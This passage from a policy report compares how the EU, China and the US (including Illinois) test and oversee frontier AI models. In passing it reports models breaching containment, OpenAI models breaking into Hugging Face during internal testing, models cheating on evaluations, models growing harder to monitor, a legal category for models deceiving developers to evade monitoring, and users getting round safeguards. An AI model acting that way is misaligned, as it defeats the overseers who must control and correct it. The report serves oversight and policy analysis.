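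The office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. It separately sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission has not said how many. Virkkunen explained that not every developer received them, because the office had already been in close contact with some. Reports that the office questioned more than 30 companies about safety combine the two sets of requests.

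The safety questions covered how a developer stops people or AI systems from stealing its model, how much access it gives outside evaluators, what it does with their recommendations and how it monitors use after release. The office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin describes. The European Commission confirmed requests to both companies in its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. It asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Scientific Panel, which had held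 a special meeting on loss of control in October, contributed some of the questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

This is an investigation in the ordinary sense, and press reports have called it one. Under the procedural rules, however, formal proceedings that could lead to a fine begin only when the Commission opens them. By 25 November 2026 it had announced no such proceedings, no compulsory evaluation of a model and no fine against a developer of general-purpose models.

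By then, more than 29 months had passed since the Act's adoption. The first binding request for information had come after about 26 months, but the first binding assessment, which marks the end of the set-up time, had not yet taken place.

### Dialogue before sanctions

The European Commission regards its compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the dialogues will continue, and probably intensify, after August 2026, and that it will use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

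There is a reasonable case for dialogue. The duties are new, parts of them are unclear, and a company that wants to comply can often fix a problem faster than the Commission can prove a violation. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice. Dialogue also suits an office with few staff, since a contested fine could occupy its lawyers and engineers for years. Talks can also produce binding commitments without a long court case.

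Fines also carry political risks. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are also American. Delaying enforcement may therefore look attractive for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is having a productive dialogue with a company or avoiding a conflict.

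Critics fear that companies will learn to treat the rules as optional. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use them actively. They argued that the regime would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Lawfare warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

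In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders in another open letter to support the full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims, such as those about computing use and test results. More dialogue would not resolve this objection, because a cooperative company can still be wrong about its own model.

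The record so far partly supports the critics. Companies left informal questions about copyright unanswered often enough that the office had to write to them formally, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after their incidents did not satisfy it. In both cases the office moved from dialogue to formal requests, as the Commission had promised, but it has not yet shown that it will go further.

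The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, suggests that it could be firm without rushing to fines. The main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but according to Lawfare, platforms took the law more seriously because of them. The team that handled the cases was larger than the AI Office and had years of experience in competition cases. Less than four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office was not clearly behind that pace. It will fall behind if the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic lead to neither an evaluation nor binding commitments.

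## China's registration of generative AI services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had put 1,245 generative AI services through a safety procedure by the end of October 2026, according to its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By late November, the EU's AI Office had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model.

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's Cyberspace Administration and six other national bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and the regulator published its first list of services in April 2024. Set-up therefore took at most nine months.

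### Who must register

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or purely internal business use. A provider must go through the safety procedure if its service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). There is no threshold for users, revenue or computing power, so officials decide which services must comply. Officials have applied the requirement to a chat program inside WeChat and to two websites that passed users' questions on to other companies' models.

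A company that offers its own model must complete a "filing" with the national regulator. If a product only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its provider needs a simpler "registration" with the provincial internet office. Either way, the product must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### From self-assessment to filing

The procedure starts with a safety assessment, which the developer may do itself or hire an outside agency to do. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out what the assessment must cover. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 of the Measures requires.

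For each requirement, the developer records whether its service meets it, fails it or falls outside it, and attaches evidence. If the developer assessed the service itself, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal part. A developer can report a failure and still apply if it explains what it did instead or how it plans to meet the requirement, but officials then have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

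A developer applies to the internet office of its province, or of a city with the same rank, such as Beijing. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives a weekday telephone number for questions and applications in Beijing. The national regulator completes the filing and adds the service to its public list.

Officials can repeat the developer's tests. Regulators can also use the 2024 document as a reference when judging how safe a service is, and its successor describes how an examiner should read company records, draw samples and interview staff. The regulator does not say in its notices how often officials run their own tests.

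### What the test measures

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It kept the earlier document's main thresholds and its list of 31 risks. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
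|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

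The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and medium the service offers, and updates them at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the developer chooses which risks the other 870 address. Staff then put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and read the answers. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The developer also draws 1,000 questions and has software check the answers by looking for keywords or classifying them, with the same 90 per cent pass rate.

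Two further sets, each of at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, on the values and discrimination risks, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The developer samples 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so it cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

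Developers must also check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 per cent of these must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable.

A chatbot can fail for refusing too many ordinary questions even if it produces far less unacceptable content than one that passes. In a hypothetical example, one chatbot gives 70 unacceptable answers in the staff check and 80 in the software check, so it scores 93 and 92 per cent. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 per cent) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4 per cent), and it passes. A second chatbot gives only 20 unacceptable answers in each check and refuses 297 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It fails because it also refuses 24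 ordinary questions about Chinese history and customs, which is 8 per cent of the 300 it should answer.

The pass rates are calculated across all risks, with no minimum score for any single one. Suppose a developer writes the minimum 50 questions about promoting terrorism in a set of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5 per cent. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that set are about terrorism, the minimum allowed, a sample of 300 will include about 12. A chatbot that answers all 12 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96 per cent.

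### How many services, and how long they wait

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the mid-2026 figures.

| Date | National filings | Local registrations |
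|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Each filing is for a service, and one company may file several, so the number of companies is lower, though still far above the handful of developers that American frontier laws cover.

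In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving each applicant individual guidance (gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). They announced this at a press conference on the city's digital economy, where they had good reason to present a favorable figure. The figure covers only Beijing, which accounts for about a quarter of all national filings, with 325 by late October.

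### What happens to services that skip it

In September 2026 the regulator published ten enforcement cases, two of which involved missing AI safety assessments. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reports that a company in Sichuan ran a chat and image program inside WeChat without an assessment and without labelling the output as AI-generated. The regulator ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed questions to other companies' models. It received a warning and orders to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible. Neither company was fined, while several others in the batch paid fines for poor data security.

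In April 2026 the authorities also began a campaign against what they called disorder in AI applications, including unfiled models. By early July they had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total also covers weak content filters, missing labels and poisoned training data, so the number of products that had skipped the filing is unknown. Provincial offices did much of the work through online patrols, site visits and summonses to companies. Huawei added a filing check to its app store, which can stop an unfiled product before officials see it.

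### Why China could start so quickly

The regulator already had provincial offices that handled similar paperwork, so it did not need to build an organisation first. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file them and assess their safety, and from January 2023 a similar filing duty covered AI-generated voices, images and text (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The Measures extended this procedure to generative AI services.

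The test was also comparatively easy to write because it measures a model's output, and Chinese internet companies had long experience of filtering text and images for forbidden content. TC260 released a draft in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024, while most of the European standards are still unfinished. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft the Chinese text, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This gave the companies influence over the rules they would have to meet, but it also meant that people who knew the products helped to write the test.

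Self-assessment meant the government did not have to find assessors. Under the 2024 document, staff must read at least 5,600 items by hand: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses in the refusal tests. At a minute each, this takes 93 hours, or a little over two assessor-weeks. Doing it for all 1,245 services would take about 60 people a year. The developers do this work, and companies that build on a filed model avoid most of it.

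China also avoided delay by giving officials discretion over definitions. They could start with a phrase as loose as "social mobilisation capabilities" and settle its meaning case by case, whereas the EU has to define its categories precisely enough for a company to challenge them in court. The Chinese approach is quick, but a company near the boundary can't be sure whether it has to file until an official tells it.

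### Catastrophic risks and the plans of November 2026

The test barely covers catastrophic risks. The 2024 document told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions, thresholds or pass rates for these risks. The requirements of the 2025 standard omit the passage.

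Some dangerous answers would still count against a model. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism, or under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the test examines single answers to questions, so it would not measure a model's ability to carry out a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could have passed it. The internal test of those models would not have required a filing in China, because the Measures exclude research.

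On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced plans that could fill part of this gap. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still has no single national AI law and that the commission wants to speed up work on one. Zhou (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reports that the plans include safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle. The commission also wants developers to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

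Standards for a model's whole life cycle could apply during training and internal testing, before the filing duty begins. The authorities would learn from incident reports about failures that a question-and-answer test misses. But the commission gave no date for the law and did not name any dangerous ability that developers would have to test for. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) presents the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as background to the plans, which suggests that loss of control may get more attention than it has so far.

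The plans would also make extending the regime slower. The commission promised transition periods, clearer enforcement standards and a network of assessment and certification services. If outside certifiers take over work that developers now do themselves, China will need to find and supervise them, as the EU is struggling to do.

### How fair the process is

The Chinese regime comes closer to a common standard than Illinois, where each developer sets its own thresholds. In China, every developer can see the same pass rates in advance and knows roughly how large a test to prepare. However, each developer writes its own questions and decides which answers are acceptable, so one company can set itself an easier test than another. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard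 in such a competitive industry.

A developer that tests its own system is not an independent assessor. Personal signatures give managers a reason to be careful, but they don't remove the company's interest in passing. Official review adds a second opinion, but the government has its own interest in what chatbots say about it. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) criticises the way political requirements have entered the design and operation of AI systems. The test supports that criticism, since it counts harming the national image as a safety failure alongside promoting terrorism.

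The 955 local registrations suggest that small companies can afford to comply if they build on a model that has already been filed. A small company with its own model has a heavier burden because, whatever its revenue, it must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it weekly and refresh its question sets monthly.

Supporters can point out that Chinese AI has grown despite all this. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face finding that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8 per cent. The rising number of filings in China is better evidence that companies can tolerate the procedure, because downloads abroad do not depend on a Chinese filing.

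Trade secrets are fairly safe from competitors because the assessment reports go to officials and don't appear in the public notices. But this also means outsiders can't check whether a listed service deserved to pass. The notices count only completed filings, so nobody outside the government can work out how many applications failed. TC260's document contains no appeal procedure, so a rejected developer would have to rely on general administrative law and argue its case without knowing how officials had treated similar applicants.

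## The US government's testing centre for frontier models

A small office in the Commerce Department tests American developers' most capable models, often before release, but only with the developers' consent. It cannot order a change or stop a release, and the US has no federal equivalent of China's filing duty. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign competitors.

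The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September the White House presented an executive order that used the term, along with a voluntary accord with developers (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By 12 October, the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published that day. It is still part of NIST.

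### What an evaluation covers

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier partnerships with renegotiated terms. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The developer supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the main risks as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The centre also examines foreign models, mainly Chinese ones, for security flaws, backdoors and signs of foreign influence.

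The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, points out that a model's benchmark score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Testers have to try several set-ups to find the model's real limit. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem, found the answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

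Of the seven things a working regime needs, the centre has competent assessors, some test methods, and access for as long as developers allow it. It has no law defining who is covered, no agreed standard for what is safe enough, no formal decision that a developer could contest, and no penalty to impose.

The centre is trying to improve test methods. On 24 November 2026 it published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The tribunal in the invented virus case could not judge uplift. The guidance will be voluntary, though, and even with a good way to measure uplift, someone must still decide how much is too much.

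### What the work costs

The centre had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A full version, at $84 million a year, could do everything the administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

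Most of the larger sum pays for staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person. It publishes the cost of four areas of work and the percentages it adds for overhead, contracts and computing. The other amounts in this table are worked back from the $84 million total.

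| Part of the full budget | $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | IFP's estimate |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | IFP's estimate |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | IFP's estimate |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | IFP's estimate |
| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 | Remainder |
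| Other overhead | about 6.5 | 10% of the rows above |
| Contracts and grants | about 7.1 | 10% of staff and overhead |
| Computing | about 5.7 | 8% of staff and overhead |

If the money in the first five rows all went on staff, it would pay for about 185 people. The remainder, for leadership and support, looks high. IFP suggests one support worker for every six to ten specialists, which would make the total $74 million to $79 million, so $84 million is best treated as an upper estimate. At the same cost per person, the centre's $15 million would pay for 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

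Developing the tests costs almost twice as much as running them and monitoring the field, and the development cost would not fall if there were fewer firms to test. IFP expects development to take a smaller share of spending later, because it thinks a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, because models improve quickly and sometimes find ways to cheat, a problem the centre itself has written about.

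Congress has been reluctant to pay for the full version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of IFP's limited centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. An authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, and a separate law has to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number.

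### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, the American centre's counterpart, has almost six times its money and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy. That lets it spend nearly twice as much per employee. The Associated Press puts the American allocation at an eighth of the British budget, but leaves out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, about the cost of IFP's full centre. IFP calculates that the American centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its institute.

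The British institute also has no power over developers and relies on voluntary tests, but it seems to get more done. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Some American findings may be classified, so the documents probably understate the centre's work. The institute also has closer links to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency.

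Money explains only part of the difference. The American centre employs respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

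### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an order that set up a separate federal process for testing models, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking abilities and to choose the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the developer would release the model to "trusted partners", chosen with the government's help, before any wider release.

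Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi and colleagues still expect some pressure to take part, because a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts.

Sixty days is very quick compared with the work on the European standards, but the agencies had less to agree on. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The agencies also did not have to persuade companies or the public that the threshold was right, because it is secret.

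Secrecy makes the process harder to trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its errors. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

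The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build the benchmark, although the government already had a centre that tested frontier models. Transformer reports that the centre is still expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework.

### The block on Mythos and Fable

The order promised no licensing, but the same month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single firm that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the models Mythos and Fable, and came after researchers found that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mills describes it as the first use of American export controls directly on a model's weights.

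The centre belongs to the department that sent the letter, and it appears to have tested the model days before the model went offline. But Transformer found that the centre's results had little influence. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, but the decision came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former AI czar. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access. The centre had a similarly small role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

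Commerce could act so fast because it already had power over exports and did not need a safety standard to use it. This is useful in an emergency, but it is a poor way to regulate, because a developer can't prepare for a test that nobody has described, and rivals can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way.

In June the administration also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let it resume. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) argues that the centre's published work had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models, such as those from DeepSeek. In November the Associated Press still described the research as unpublished.

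The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the centre continues to issue guidance on how to test. The findings it no longer publishes are mostly those on American models, and customers and foreign regulators cannot rely on tests whose results they cannot see.

Since then the centre has moved closer to the White House. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. The block on Mythos and Fable gives some support to both sides, because the centre had little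 influence where it was and political advisers made the decision.

### Bills that would add authority

Several bills would give the centre, or a successor, the legal powers it lacks. The most modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which House members approved in committee with $20 million a year. It would keep testing voluntary but write the centre into law, so that a future administration could not close it on its own. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

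Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private "independent verification organisations" to audit models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also suspend many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most Democrats found the suspension too broad, and the draft stalled.

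After the summer's incidents, members of Congress became more willing to consider compulsory powers. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that he wanted rules in place before something "horrifying" happened.

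By early December three stronger proposals were in circulation, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
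| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, with tests before internal use as well as before release |

The SAFE draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, about six months after the first Illinois audits.

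### Examiners who stay at the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, also calls for federal examiners to work inside the companies day to day, as government supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities and would review safeguards while a model was being built. An audit after release would come too late for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

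The examiners would work from a common hazard scale that matches each level of danger with required safeguards, like those the government already uses for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to test it against real incidents and publish it.

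That deadline looks too short. NIST has allowed 90 days just for comments on its uplift guidance, which covers one kind of measurement and is not binding. China's standards committee finalised its test about four months after publishing a draft, but that test mostly measures what a chatbot says. For a hazard scale, many agencies would have to agree on how dangerous an ability has to be before a company must lock the model down.

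*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how resident examiners might work. A team of 10 to 12 people joins a developer called Unicorn AI and reads its test results and records of internal decisions. When Unicorn wants to use a new model internally, it gives 45 days' notice, and a separate group of specialists from a national laboratory has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards. They find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown. Unicorn gets a written finding and has seven days to propose a remedy. Internal use stops in the meantime because Unicorn's own safety framework, which the government has approved, requires it.

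The resident team learns things that a visiting auditor would miss. In the story, its leader would notice if an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks took two. But years in the same office can make examiners sympathetic to the company. Having separate specialists test every developer reduces that risk.

The cost would be high by the centre's current standards. Five developers would need 50 to 60 resident examiners, more than the centre's entire 2026 budget could have paid for. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the fictional regime, and twelve teams would have 120 to 144 people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost $42 million to $50 million a year, not counting the specialists who test the models. Even the higher figure is less than the price of one fighter plane, which IFP puts at about $84 million. Finding that many qualified people would probably be harder than paying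 them.

### Objections to approval before release

In *Certified Uncertain*, Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group, argues that governments should not require models to pass a test before release. Depp points out that no finite set of tests can prove that a model will behave well with every user, tool and later update. Many dangers arise only when a customer connects the model to its own data and systems. One of Depp's examples is the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which outside experts spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of donated computing credits but reached only preliminary conclusions.

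This is a good argument against certifying any model as "safe", but a weaker one against a power to stop a model that has failed. Testers who watch a model break into a well-defended network know that it can, even though they would have learned much less if it hadn't broken in. Depp accepts that tests uncover real problems and wants developers to keep testing throughout a model's life. The disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to act on what the tests find.

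Depp's economic objection is that licences favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over billions of dollars in revenue, unlike a start-up or a group that gives its model away. Large companies therefore have a reason to support regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) fits this pattern because it calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, although the requirement would also bind Microsoft's own frontier models. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare small firms the cost.

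Approval can also make it harder for injured people to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court barred certain claims over a medical device because federal regulators had approved its design. An AI developer might try to use a passed government test in the same way. Depp therefore wants Congress to specify that passing is not an automatic defence, which would answer the objection while keeping the tests.

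A regulator with too few testers could also delay a release simply by not getting round to testing the model. *The Frontier Scenario* therefore lets the developer go ahead if the testers find nothing within 30 days, with extensions only for a stated reason. This limit protects developers, but an understaffed regulator would let models through without examining them properly.

Finally, Depp warns that a voluntary test can become a compulsory checkpoint once the government has built a system to run it. Events in June 2026 suggest that having such a system matters less than Depp fears. The administration blocked Mythos and Fable under an export law when the classified benchmark had been in development for at most a few weeks. Even without a licensing regime, developers risked a sudden ban, with no published standard to meet and no deadline for officials to decide.

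## Audits of the largest US developers: the Illinois law and the White House accord

While Congress debates its own bills, three states have passed binding rules for frontier developers. California passed SB 53 first, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

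All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, and Latham & Watkins found no comparable requirement in the other two laws.

In late September six companies also promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and in December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year. If they meet that deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any.

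### Frameworks and incident reports

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

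Outsiders can therefore compare what companies promise, but without an audit they have no regular way to find out whether a company keeps its promises. The state will probably learn of a broken promise only from an employee or after something has gone wrong.

The incident reports are a weak substitute because the law defines an incident narrowly. Under the Illinois law, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

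The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company would have had to report the break-in only if it counted as this kind of deception. Lawyers could argue either side, since OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

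### What the Illinois auditor does

Only developers above both the 10^26-operation and $500 million thresholds need an audit. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework covering the ten topics, follows it and keeps it up to date. The auditor also reviews the reports the company publishes with each new model and the summaries of internal-use risks it sends the state, and checks whether the company has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

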